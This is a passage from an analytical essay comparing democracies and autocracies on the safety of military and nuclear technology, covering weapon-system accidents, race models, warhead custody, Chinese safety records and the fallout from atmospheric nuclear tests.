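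Perrow's theory offers another explanation for part of the accident. Aegis may have given the airliner's tracking number to an American aircraft landing nearby, so that the crew read the wrong plane's altitude. Ding accepts that this may have happened but argues that designers should have foreseen the risk and added an alert. He has some evidence from before the shootdown. GAO's auditors had finished interviews for a critical review of Aegis testing by March 1988, though they published it three weeks after the shootdown. They found that the tests had let crews guess roughly where and when a threat would come.

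The Patriot, an Army air defence system, shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. An American pilot also destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his plane. These three incidents made up a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in that war. In one, Patriot radars working close together produced false missile tracks, an interaction that would have been hard to predict. But the system's trouble telling friend from foe had already shown up in training exercises, and a Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

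Ten sailors died in the collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain*. High reliability theory partly explains the accident, since the crew were exhausted and poorly trained on the ship's new navigation system. But the Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. The captain, who found some automated functions confusing, had got used to running the system in a backup mode that removed safeguards. The crew became confused about which station controlled what.

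Ding's contrasting case is the planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had developed it in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the surge in flights overloaded the software, the team repaired it within 12 hours, and the armed forces directed 2,627 flights during the operation. One successful mission is weak evidence, as Ding acknowledges, and a failure there would have been less dangerous than one in a missile system. He also has no cases of waterfall software that worked safely, so he can't estimate how much the waterfall method raises the risk.

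All four cases are American, because Ding had access to American records and interviewees. They show that one democracy can produce both good and bad software, depending on how it buys the software. The Senate investigators found something similar in 1980. The Air Force had split the management of missile warning among several commands, and it bought the computers under the same rules as payroll machines. NORAD conceived its system in 1968 but did not bring it into use until 1979. An autocracy that buys weapons through large contractors could easily have the same problems, but Ding's evidence can't show whether it would have them more often than a democracy would.

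### Racing a rival

Rivalry could make a careful organisation hurry. Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model of two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version makes both victory and disaster more likely, and a disaster hurts both states. States may learn more while they wait, and a state that fully masters the technology can use it safely.

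In the model, whether a state cuts corners depends mainly on how far ahead or behind it is, how much safety it must give up for performance, and the enmity between the rivals. Enmity measures how bad it is to lose the race, on a scale where winning is 0 and a disaster is 1 for each state. It falls between the two, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

A simplified version of the choice, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a state knows that its rival will master the technology next year. If it waits, it will lose, at a cost equal to the enmity, *e*. If it deploys now, it has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 39 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly and then losing. The average cost of deploying is:

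0.11 × 1 + 0.50 × *e*

The state deploys if enmity is above 0.22 and waits if it is below. At an enmity of 0.3, for example, its loss is 0.30 if it waits and 0.26 if it deploys. At 0.2, the losses are 0.20 and 0.21.

Stafford and colleagues find in their model that a state slightly behind a hated rival can be more dangerous than one level with it, because the laggard has a chance of winning only if it takes a risk. A state hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can get the same performance more safely. Drexel and Kelley's claim that countries take bigger risks when catching up fits the model, but only where enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning.

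Safer technology can also backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys the most powerful version while one is ahead if each attempt carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage of the race. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

The model leaves out regime type. Its two states have the same aims and differ only in how much they know. It therefore shows that rivalry alone can produce recklessness, but not that regimes behave alike. Regime type could easily be added by changing how much a leader loses in a disaster. If a dictator who controlled the press felt only half the loss, he would gamble in the example above whenever enmity exceeded 0.11. Regime type may also affect enmity. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice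 safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think that Russia might.

Secrecy can make a race worse because each side has to guess how far the other has got. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a state which overestimates its rival may put too much effort into power and too little into safety. A secretive autocracy could therefore make a democracy less careful.

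Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, warned in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that states which believed they were in an AI arms race might shorten their tests and field unsafe systems. He denied that such a race was under way, because arms races involve abnormally fast growth in military spending and AI took up only about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. Armed forces already accept many accidents as part of their work. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020.

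Scharre's main example of shortened testing is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. He also cites the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight. Neither case involved a race with a foreign rival. The V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the example is better evidence about organisations than about races. The Pentagon's present hurry to field AI, with China in mind, is closer to what Scharre feared. He still thinks regimes differ, and writes that Russia and China care less about safety than the United States does.

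### Who corrects the fault

Even if organisations and rivalry cause most accidents, regime type may decide whether anybody fixes the fault afterwards. The American false warnings are good evidence for this. Newspapers reported the 1979 alarm within days. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for an inquiry two weeks after the second alarm of June 1980, and Senators Hart and Goldwater reported that October. By then NORAD had changed the format of its test message, given its staff a display of what they were sending and begun testing software at a separate site. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, published in May 1981, blamed poor management and inadequate computers. The Soviet public did not learn of Petrov's alarm until the 1990s.

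Foreign governments can benefit from this openness too. After American newspapers reported the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". One of Carter's advisers considered the administration's reply insulting.

But public exposure did not solve everything. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the changes had cost more than $16 million, that the general state of the system still resembled what GAO's auditors had found four years earlier, and that NORAD was still using incompatible computers. Ding found that official inquiries often look no further than the crew. The Pentagon's 153-page report on the *Vincennes* does not mention RCA. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy agreed to put physical throttles back and dismissed the ship's senior officers, but it did not punish the people who bought or designed the navigation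 system.

States sometimes correct dangerous systems without public pressure. After the 1983 false alarm, the Soviet armed forces changed their early-warning system to check alerts against a satellite in a different orbit, although they kept the incident secret. Some American improvements also began with insiders. In 1980 a repairman dropped a socket into a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, causing a fuel leak and an explosion that threw a nuclear warhead out of the silo. The American Scholar recounts how the Air Force blamed a mechanic who had died trying to stop the leak. Engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, eventually persuaded the Pentagon to adopt safer designs, often against the Air Force's opposition. They had argued for these designs for years inside a secret programme, where they had more influence than voters did.

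## The case that autocracies can be careful too

Some scholars think that autocracies can be careful without public pressure, as the Soviet armed forces were after Petrov's alarm. They argue that autocrats closely guard anything a rival could use to overthrow them, above all nuclear warheads. They also argue that a state can enforce safety in ordinary industries without a free press, as China seems to have done with its airlines and nuclear power stations.

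### Keeping warheads away from soldiers

Every nuclear state faces what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Its weapons should always work when the leader orders their use and never go off otherwise, but precautions that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. A missile with its warhead mounted is ready within minutes, but a frightened or mutinous crew might fire it. Storing the warhead in a distant depot prevents this, but the enemy may destroy the missile before the warhead arrives. A ruler who worries about coups has an extra reason to keep warheads in depots.

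An informant told the CIA (1963) that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, guarded the nuclear depots and escorted warheads by rail, in special containers, to the units that would fire them. A general plotting against the Kremlin would have needed the KGB's help as well as his own troops to get warheads. The Defence Ministry had its own warhead organisation, which the Federation of American Scientists' profile *12th Main Directorate* describes as effectively invisible to the Soviet public. The organisation's troops still handle all Russian warheads not mounted on missiles or aircraft.

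Soviet leaders were also reluctant to let commanders decide for themselves when to use nuclear weapons. In the summer of 1962 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovskii, considered allowing General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet force in Cuba, to fire short-range nuclear missiles at an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Officials drafted the order, but Malinovskii declined to sign it. During the missile crisis Pliev could not order the release of the warheads, which his forces stored apart from the missiles. Eisenhower had given American commanders in Europe the authority that Malinovskii refused to Pliev. But Moscow had less control over the four submarines it sent towards Cuba. Each carried a nuclear torpedo, and an officer on one later recalled that the captain had ordered his crew to ready it while American ships were dropping practice depth charges.

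The United States began with a similar separation. After 1945 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the American bombs, but during the 1950s the armed forces took over most of them to be able to use them quickly. Members of Congress who toured bases in Europe in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and a lone American sentry guarding them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. These locks prevent a weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code, so troops can keep a warhead nearby without having full control of it.

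Other parts of the American armed forces resisted the locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the missiles' codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Crews on American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside until 1997, and British crews still can. Blair, who also studied the Soviet system, thought its safeguards against unauthorised launch were in some respects stricter than the American ones.

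Storing warheads apart from bombers and missiles also prevents some accidents, because a warhead in a depot can't go down with a bomber. The B-52s that crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard were carrying them because American commanders wanted to be able to strike at once. But fear of a coup leads an autocrat to guard finished warheads, which could be used against him, and gives him no particular reason to protect the workers who make the plutonium. Fear of coups also doesn't explain every case of separate storage. India, a democracy whose army has never seized power, has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles.

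### The people in the Soviet launch system

In the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow might kill them before they could order retaliation. To guard against this, the Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership had to switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors then looked for the flashes, shocks and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

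Hoffman reports that the Soviets considered and rejected a version of Perimeter with no people in it. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system, regarded the officers in the bunker as a last safeguard against a mistaken launch. It's uncertain how free they would have been to refuse, since they were trained in what to do once the conditions were met. Still, a party autocracy, acting in secret and at a very tense time, made the more cautious choice by keeping them there, and its leaders had their own survival at stake.

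Perimeter may have made a false alarm less dangerous in another way. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Soviet doctrine relied mainly on striking back after an attack or launching on warning, while the enemy's missiles were still in the air. A leader who knew retaliation would follow even if he died had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But Moscow kept the system secret, and Americans learned of it only when Blair wrote about it in 1993. Until then, American planners could have believed that destroying the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, the belief that a system like Perimeter ought to dispel.

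### What is changing in China

China has kept warheads and launchers apart for longer than any other major nuclear power. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that it has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them away from their launchers, in regional depots and a central store in the Qinling mountains. The analyst Mark Stokes, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010), wrote that the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, gave warheads special treatment because of their political significance and the potential consequences of "an accident, incident, or unauthorized use". If he is right, China's leaders consider accidents and disloyalty together and use the same depots to guard against both.

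This arrangement may be changing. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. In January 2026, *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang 2026) reported American intelligence that a third of the silos at the new bases held missiles, although a Chinese white paper of November 2025 had repeated the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though the satellites may have missed it. They add that a loaded silo may not hold a nuclear warhead. If China does arm these missiles, their brigades will probably attach the warheads on site, whereas higher-level units do this for other brigades.

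The Pentagon also thinks that China intends to launch on warning, and it counted five Chinese early-warning satellites by early 2025. In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion commander with five minutes before a simulated missile strike chose to launch on the spot instead of evacuating. If China adopts launch on warning, its leaders will have to judge whether a warning is false, as Petrov did in 1983, but with a newer system whose errors they have had less time to learn. The United States and Russia already have this posture.

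Xi Jinping's distrust of his generals may slow the change. In 2023 he replaced the two most senior officers of the Rocket Force, which runs the land-based missiles, with men from the navy and the air force. Kristensen and colleagues think these purges make him unlikely to hand over warheads in normal times. The same purges revealed much poorer care in construction. The faults became public through American intelligence, which reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly for a launch. That spring, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos at one field, probably to hide repairs.

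### Why rivals shared some locks and not others

Even a ruler who wants safer weapons may lack technology that a rival has. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the new coded locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked for help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its weapons but did not supply the locks.

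Ding tries to explain this pattern in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), attributing much of the difference to the technology. The early locks were simple enough that a capable rival needed little help beyond hearing the idea. Later ones were built deep into the warhead, and another country could copy them only if its engineers worked closely with American ones for a long time. That would risk revealing how each side's warheads worked, so it required trust that took years to build. Politics remains important in his argument because it affects whether scientists get enough time together to build that trust.

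Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, recount that the heads of the American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began an exchange in 1995. Its first substantial joint project demonstrated, at a civilian site in China, how to guard nuclear material and keep track of it. In 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox alleged that China was using the exchange to spy. Independent experts disputed the charge, but the Chinese laboratories suspended direct contact. Siegfried Hecker ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when the exchange began. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer that was "eager to learn".

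Civilian cooperation lasted longer, and the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, although unofficial experts met at the centre in July 2026. How carefully an autocracy manages its weapons may therefore depend partly on its rival. If a Chinese warhead lacks a modern lock, the cause could be Beijing's indifference or Washington's refusal to help.

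### Safety without a free press

Ding's other line of work starts from China's safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power. He told Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy behind AI2050, that China had achieved "a remarkable safety record" in both fields and often led the world on the usual measures. When the US Federal Aviation Administration was trying to help India improve its air safety, it held up China as a model. This is puzzling under the accountability argument, because India is a democracy with a lively press and China is a one-party state.

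China's airline safety record is the best evidence that autocracies can be careful. Chinese airliners crashed often in the early 1990s, and a 1994 crash near Xi'an killed 160 people. After a crash at Yichun in August 2010 killed 44, Chinese airlines went more than eleven years without another fatal crash of a passenger jet, while carrying hundreds of millions of people a year. The run ended in March 2022, when a China Eastern jet fell from cruising height, killing all 132 people aboard. Two years later the Chinese regulator said it had found no problem with the aircraft, the crew's qualifications or the weather, and gave no cause.

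In a journal paper accepted in January 2026, Ding and Li attribute such records to international industry associations whose members share one reputation. A crash in one country may make passengers afraid to fly in another, so every airline suffers from the worst airline's mistakes. Strong companies therefore have a selfish reason to train and pressure weak ones. After Chernobyl, nuclear plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends engineers to inspect members' plants and keeps their findings confidential. Ding thinks private peer pressure can work better than public shaming in these industries.

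Ding and Li test the theory on nuclear power, civil aviation and chemicals. The chemical industry also has an international safety programme, which Canadian companies began after Bhopal, but China has thousands of small chemical firms that foreigners have never heard of. A fire at one of them does little harm to the reputation of a German or American company, and China's safety record in chemicals is correspondingly worse. Explosions at a warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in 2015, and an explosion at a plant in Xiangshui killed 78 in 2019. China's airlines had their long safe run under the same government, so regime type alone can't explain either record.

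The theory gives the Chinese state only a small role, but the state mattered too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China had 10.8 gigawatts of nuclear power at the end of 2010 and planned to reach 40 by 2020, and might reportedly aim for twice that. On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami that wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant, Premier Wen Jiabao's cabinet stopped approving new plants until it had new safety rules. Dialogue Earth's *Public fears check Chinese nuclear* reports that the freeze lasted 15 months and ended when a safety audit was published. A government that put growth above everything else would probably not have done this. As the article's title suggests, the government may also have worried about public opinion, which has some influence even without elections.

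New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* is more critical, arguing that officials put the expansion of nuclear power ahead of safety and that regulators could not keep up. A 2021 incident at the Taishan nuclear plant gives some support to both views. Damaged fuel rods released radioactive gas into a reactor's cooling water. This became public because the French company that had helped build the plant asked the American government for permission to give technical help, and without the foreign partners it might never have come out. The plant's French co-owner said that in France it would have shut the reactor down, and the Chinese operator did so about a week later.

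Chinese aviation got its pilots and mechanics to report errors by punishing silence more heavily, which shows that an autocracy can solve the reporting problem with its own tools. This probably works only where a regulator can find out what people have concealed. Chinese airlines have had to record and review flight data since the late 1990s, so a pilot who conceals a hard landing may well be caught, but an engineer who notices a hairline crack and tells nobody is much less likely to be. Threats also teach people to report what the regulator already measures, whereas protecting those who report may encourage them to raise worries that no instrument would detect.

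### Coal mines and managed figures

Chinese safety figures may be unreliable because they are produced by officials whose careers depend on them. Coal mining is the best case for examining this problem, because researchers have found both real progress and false counting there. Official figures show that coal mining deaths fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 333 in 2018. Output more than doubled over the same period, so the death rate fell even more steeply, from 4.94 to 0.093 per million tonnes.

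Tim Wright, a historian of the Chinese coal industry, concluded that the improvement in mine safety he saw in the 2000s was largely real. The state closed thousands of small rural mines, where the death rate was several times higher than in the large state mines. These closures prevented deaths even if local officials misreported accidents. Rising coal prices also gave the remaining mines money for ventilation and machinery.

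In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied a Chinese policy that began in 2004 and gave each province a yearly ceiling for several kinds of accidental death. Going over a ceiling damaged provincial officials' chances of promotion. If the provinces had counted honestly, about as many should have ended the year slightly above a ceiling as slightly below it. Far more reported totals just below it than just above it, which Fisman and Wang took as a sign of manipulation. Provinces that set similar incentives for city officials reported larger falls in deaths, which could mean that these officials worked harder on safety or that they too learned to adjust the count.

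The death rate certainly fell a long way, though perhaps not by the 98 percent that the official figures imply. If mines reported every death in 2002, they would have had to report fewer than 2 percent of deaths in 2018 (0.093 ÷ 4.94) for the true rate to have been just as high. If they reported only half of the deaths in 2002, the share in 2018 would have had to be below 1 percent. Officials who leave a few deaths out of a total to stay under a ceiling hide a much smaller share than that.

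Fisman and Wang also found that a company's political connections endangered its workers. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015) reported that Chinese companies with a former senior official among their executives had two to three times the worker death rate of companies without one. The gap was smaller in provinces that tied promotion to safety, so the incentives that encouraged officials to manipulate the death count also seem to have led some to enforce the rules. Connections also mattered at Tianjin, where one of the warehouse's owners was the son of a former port police chief.

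Airline death counts are much harder to manipulate than mining death counts. When a Boeing crashes, American investigators and the manufacturer get involved, and passengers' relatives know that the flight didn't arrive. Ratings of nuclear plant incidents are less reliable than airline death counts because each country's own regulator assigns them.

Civil firms also answer to outsiders who have no say over weapons. An airline must satisfy European regulators to land in Frankfurt and insurers to borrow money. A missile brigade has no foreign customers, no insurer and no industry association to inspect it. Ding and Li's theory therefore predicts little about secret weapons, and gives no reason to assume that Chinese military flying is as safe as Chinese airlines. China's AI rules also apply mostly to companies that serve the public. The civil record does show that China's party autocracy has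 the administrative ability to run dangerous technology safely, so any carelessness in its weapons programmes must have another explanation.

### Party rule and one-man rule

Almost all of these examples come from the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. Personalist autocracies have a poorer record at running complicated weapons programmes. Jacques Hymans asked in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) why some countries took so long to build a nuclear bomb. All seven countries that began a serious project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. By his count, only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and they needed about 17 years.

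Hymans attributes much of the change to the kind of state that was now trying to build a bomb. A bomb project needs scientists who can work steadily for years and tell their superiors when an approach has failed. Strong institutions force a ruler to leave these scientists some professional freedom, but a ruler with personal control of the state can set impossible deadlines and reward flatterers, and good scientists then leave or stop arguing. Saddam Hussein imprisoned two of Iraq's leading nuclear scientists around 1980 and then needed one of them, Jafar Dhia Jafar, to run his bomb programme. Marshal Nie Rongzhen shielded China's weapons scientists from the worst of Mao's political campaigns, and the country tested a bomb in 1964.

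Hymans was explaining delay rather than danger, but scientists who are afraid to report a failed experiment are unlikely to report a cracked container. Stalin is hard to fit into this argument, because he was as personalist as any ruler and still had a bomb within about four years of Hiroshima. When his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, asked whether to purge physicists for holding Western ideas, Stalin is said to have replied, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." A dictator can evidently protect one project that he badly wants, though in this case the protection did not extend to shielding the project's workers from radiation.

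The political scientist Jessica Weeks found a similar divide among autocracies in how likely they are to start wars. *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) sorts them by whether other members of the elite could remove the leader and whether the leading figures were civilians or soldiers. Civilian regimes whose elites could remove the leader, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin, were no more likely than democracies to start international conflicts. Personalist rulers and military juntas were more likely to. Weeks's explanation resembles the argument about elections, except that a much smaller group holds the leader to account. Party officials who could lose their own positions in a failed war have reason to remove a leader who gambles, as Khrushchev's colleagues did two years after the Cuban missile crisis. Saddam Hussein, a personalist ruler, lost the war over Kuwait in 1991 and stayed in power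 for another 12 years.

Starting a war is a deliberate act, so Weeks's results bear on accidents only indirectly. They do suggest that some autocrats answer to people who would punish a disaster if they heard about it. Colleagues in a ruling party may hear about a secret weapons accident sooner than voters in a democracy would. The more power Xi holds alone, the less the evidence from party autocracies applies to China. He has reason to keep the warheads locked up more tightly than his predecessors did, but an officer who sees a faulty silo lid during a purge has more to fear from reporting it.

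## Nuclear tests, weapons plants and submarines

Nuclear weapons programmes allow a fairer comparison of regimes than most military technology, because the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all exploded bombs in the open air, made plutonium and built nuclear-powered submarines within a few decades of one another. If voters make governments careful, the three democracies should have taken fewer risks than the two autocracies. If secrecy and rivalry matter more, all five should have taken similar risks, especially in the early Cold War, when they were in the greatest hurry.

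### Exploding bombs in the open air

When a bomb goes off close to the ground, the fireball draws up soil, which becomes radioactive and comes down as fallout. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses radiation, assumes in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) that half of the heavier radioactive material lands near the site and another quarter within a few thousand kilometres. If the bomb goes off high enough, the debris spreads thinly around the world instead. A careful government could therefore test higher up, choose an emptier site, wait for a better wind or move people away.

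The counts below, from Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, total 528 atmospheric tests. UNSCEAR counts 543, probably because lists differ in what they include.

| Country | Atmospheric tests | Total megatons | Main sites | People downwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 141 | Nevada; Bikini and Enewetak atolls | Small towns in Nevada and Utah; Marshall Islanders |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 247 | Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan; Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic | Kazakh villagers and Russians in the Altai region; reindeer herders |
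| Britain | 21 | 8 | Australia; Malden and Christmas islands | Aboriginal Australians and ranchers |
| France | 50 | 10 | Algerian Sahara; Mururoa and Fangataufa atolls | Saharan communities; Polynesians |
| China | 23 | 22 | Lop Nur in Xinjiang | People in Xinjiang and Gansu |

Soviet scientists exploded their first nuclear bomb at Semipalatinsk on 29 August 1949. According to *Thyroid doses estimated for a cohort of people exposed to fallout* (2025), it had a yield of 22 kilotons and stood on a 30-metre tower, and the wind averaged 47 kilometres an hour. By UNSCEAR's formula, a bomb of that size would have had to explode about 190 metres up to avoid heavy local fallout. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, brought the test forward by an hour because the weather was getting worse, and nobody moved the villagers downwind. The Americans had done much the same in New Mexico in July 1945, when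 they exploded the world's first nuclear bomb, also on a 30-metre tower. They had soldiers and vehicles ready to evacuate ranchers but moved nobody, even after finding heavy fallout near some homes.

The Soviet authorities took more precautions in August 1953, five months after Stalin's death, when they tested a 400-kiloton thermonuclear bomb. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, recalled in his memoirs that the scientists had hardly considered fallout until shortly before the test, and then used an American handbook to work out where it would go. Officials moved thousands of people away. Dropping the bomb from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout but delayed the test by months, so they put it on another 30-metre tower. UNSCEAR ranks this test and the 1949 test as the two that exposed people in Kazakhstan to the most radiation.

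The United States tested its largest bombs in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations, rather than in Nevada. On 1 March 1954 it exploded a bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15, which the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) compares to 1,000 Hiroshimas. The yield was higher because one form of the lithium in the bomb, which they had expected to stay inert, produced extra fuel for the explosion.

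The bigger mistake was to fire at all in that weather. Even a 6-megaton explosion would probably have covered Rongelap atoll in heavy fallout, because the wind would have been the same. *The Bravo Accident* describes how the outlook became unfavourable at midnight and the task force ordered its ships 50 miles further out. The task force did not move the people on the islands to the east. In 1946 the United States had moved the people of Rongelap as a precaution, for test explosions more than 200 times weaker than the one it expected in 1954.

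Fallout reached 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. UNSCEAR puts the average external dose on Rongelap at 1,900 millisieverts. People receive roughly 2 millisieverts a year from natural sources, and a dose of 1,000 within a few days can make them ill. The United States evacuated the islanders within a few days. All the fishermen had radiation sickness, and *Management Considerations for Tooth Extraction in a 70-Year-Old Survivor* records that one of them died on day 207.

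Britain carried out 12 tests in Australia between 1952 and 1957, mostly at or near ground level. Scientists tracked each radioactive cloud and measured fallout across the country. But an Australian royal commission later found that the British had fired a test in October 1953 in winds their own studies had shown to be unsuitable, and had set safety rules without considering the people at two settlements downwind. Britain exploded its largest bombs high above the Pacific Ocean and three much smaller ones hung from balloons over land there. These tests produced little local fallout.

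France began with four surface tests in the Algerian Sahara in 1960 and 1961, while Algeria was fighting for independence. It moved its testing to Polynesia in 1966 and hung most of its bombs from balloons 220 to 500 metres up. This was a real precaution, and the nearest inhabited atoll, 120 kilometres away, had only 140 people. But in July 1974 rain brought down fallout on Tahiti, the most populous island in the region. *Radiological Impact of Atmospheric Nuclear Weapons Tests at Mururoa and Fangataufa Atolls* describes strong opposition from neighbouring countries, several of which set up laboratories to make their own measurements of the fallout.

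China tracked the clouds from its nuclear tests with balloons and measured radiation from aircraft and on the ground. UNSCEAR had only limited information on fallout near Lop Nur, and the Chinese dose estimates it published for towns cover only those at least 400 kilometres from the site.

### How much harm the tests did

Estimates of harm from fallout are uncertain because the cancers it causes cannot be told apart from other cancers. *Potential Health Consequences from Exposure of the United States Population*, an American government study, therefore recommends giving a range. The doses are also better known at some sites than at others.

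Around the Nevada site, researchers used meter readings and film badges to estimate doses in 300 communities with 180,000 people in total. The average dose was 2.8 millisieverts and the highest was 60 to 90. Radioactive iodine in milk gave people's thyroids much larger doses, including far from the site. In 2006 three American radiation specialists, Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land, estimated that Nevada fallout would eventually cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers across the United States, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000.

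Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (*The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, 2007) screened 3,709 people in the Marshall Islands born before the Bravo test and found 30 thyroid cancers, some of which would have occurred without the tests. The American government's estimate of extra cancers of all kinds from the tests fell from about 530 in 2004 to 170 in 2010.

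Doses near Semipalatinsk were much higher than near the Nevada test site. Estimates for several Kazakh districts range from 40 to 2,400 millisieverts, but UNSCEAR advises caution because the published figures disagree widely. In one Russian district in the Altai, people received around 2,000 millisieverts from the 1949 test, about as much as people on Rongelap received. *Assessment of Health Status in Populations* (2026) puts the number of people exposed at more than a million and says that thorough research became possible only in the early 1990s. In 2015, Grosche, Zhunussova and colleagues were still calling for researchers to establish which studies existed (*Studies of Health Effects from Nuclear Testing*).

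The British estimate for Australia is an average of 0.07 millisieverts across the whole population, so it is a poor guide to the doses of the few people living near the tests. Nobody estimated those people's external doses from the earlier tests at the time, and UNSCEAR could not establish how many people lived nearby. It had no information on people's doses from the French surface tests in Algeria. For Polynesia, French scientists estimated that the most exposed people received 1 to 5 millisieverts in the year after each of the five worst tests. In 2021 researchers at Princeton and the French newsroom Disclose recalculated the doses from the official records and got figures two to ten times higher in some places. *Cancer mortality in French Polynesia between 1984 and 1992* found an unusually high number of deaths from thyroid cancer, but fallout was an unlikely cause, since all 14 people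 who died had been at least 20 when the tests began and radioactive iodine mainly harms children.

Estimates vary most for China. Chinese estimates of external doses in towns in Gansu, 400 to 800 kilometres from the test site, run from 0.02 to 0.11 millisieverts. A later study of caesium in the soil there put the long-term dose at 1.5 to 10 millisieverts. The Japanese physicist Jun Takada has estimated that the tests killed 194,000 people. His figure is very uncertain because he could not work in China and based his calculation on a model of Soviet tests. However, China has not published the measurements that could refute it.

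The contrast between Nevada and Semipalatinsk somewhat supports the view that democracies take more care. The United States never exploded anything close to 400 kilotons above ground in Nevada, where voters lived, and it avoided firing when the wind blew towards Las Vegas or Los Angeles. But democracies did not extend this care to people with little or no say in their elections. Marshall Islanders had no vote in the United States, and many Aboriginal Australians could not vote in national elections until 1962. Polynesians were French citizens but made up a tiny part of the electorate. This fits the objection that democratic leaders protect their voters and shift risks onto others.

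Regime type also did not determine which states stopped testing in the atmosphere. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests, which was probably the most effective safety measure of the period. France, a democracy, and China, an autocracy, were both behind in the arms race and refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

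### Hanford, Mayak and Windscale

The United States began making plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, in 1944, and the Soviet Union began at Mayak, in the southern Urals, in 1948. Both plants dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. This released iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so plants can reduce the release simply by storing the fuel for a few months before dissolving it. Hanford shortened the wait in 1945 to get plutonium for the war sooner. A later study for the American government estimated that the plant released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131, most of it before 1948.

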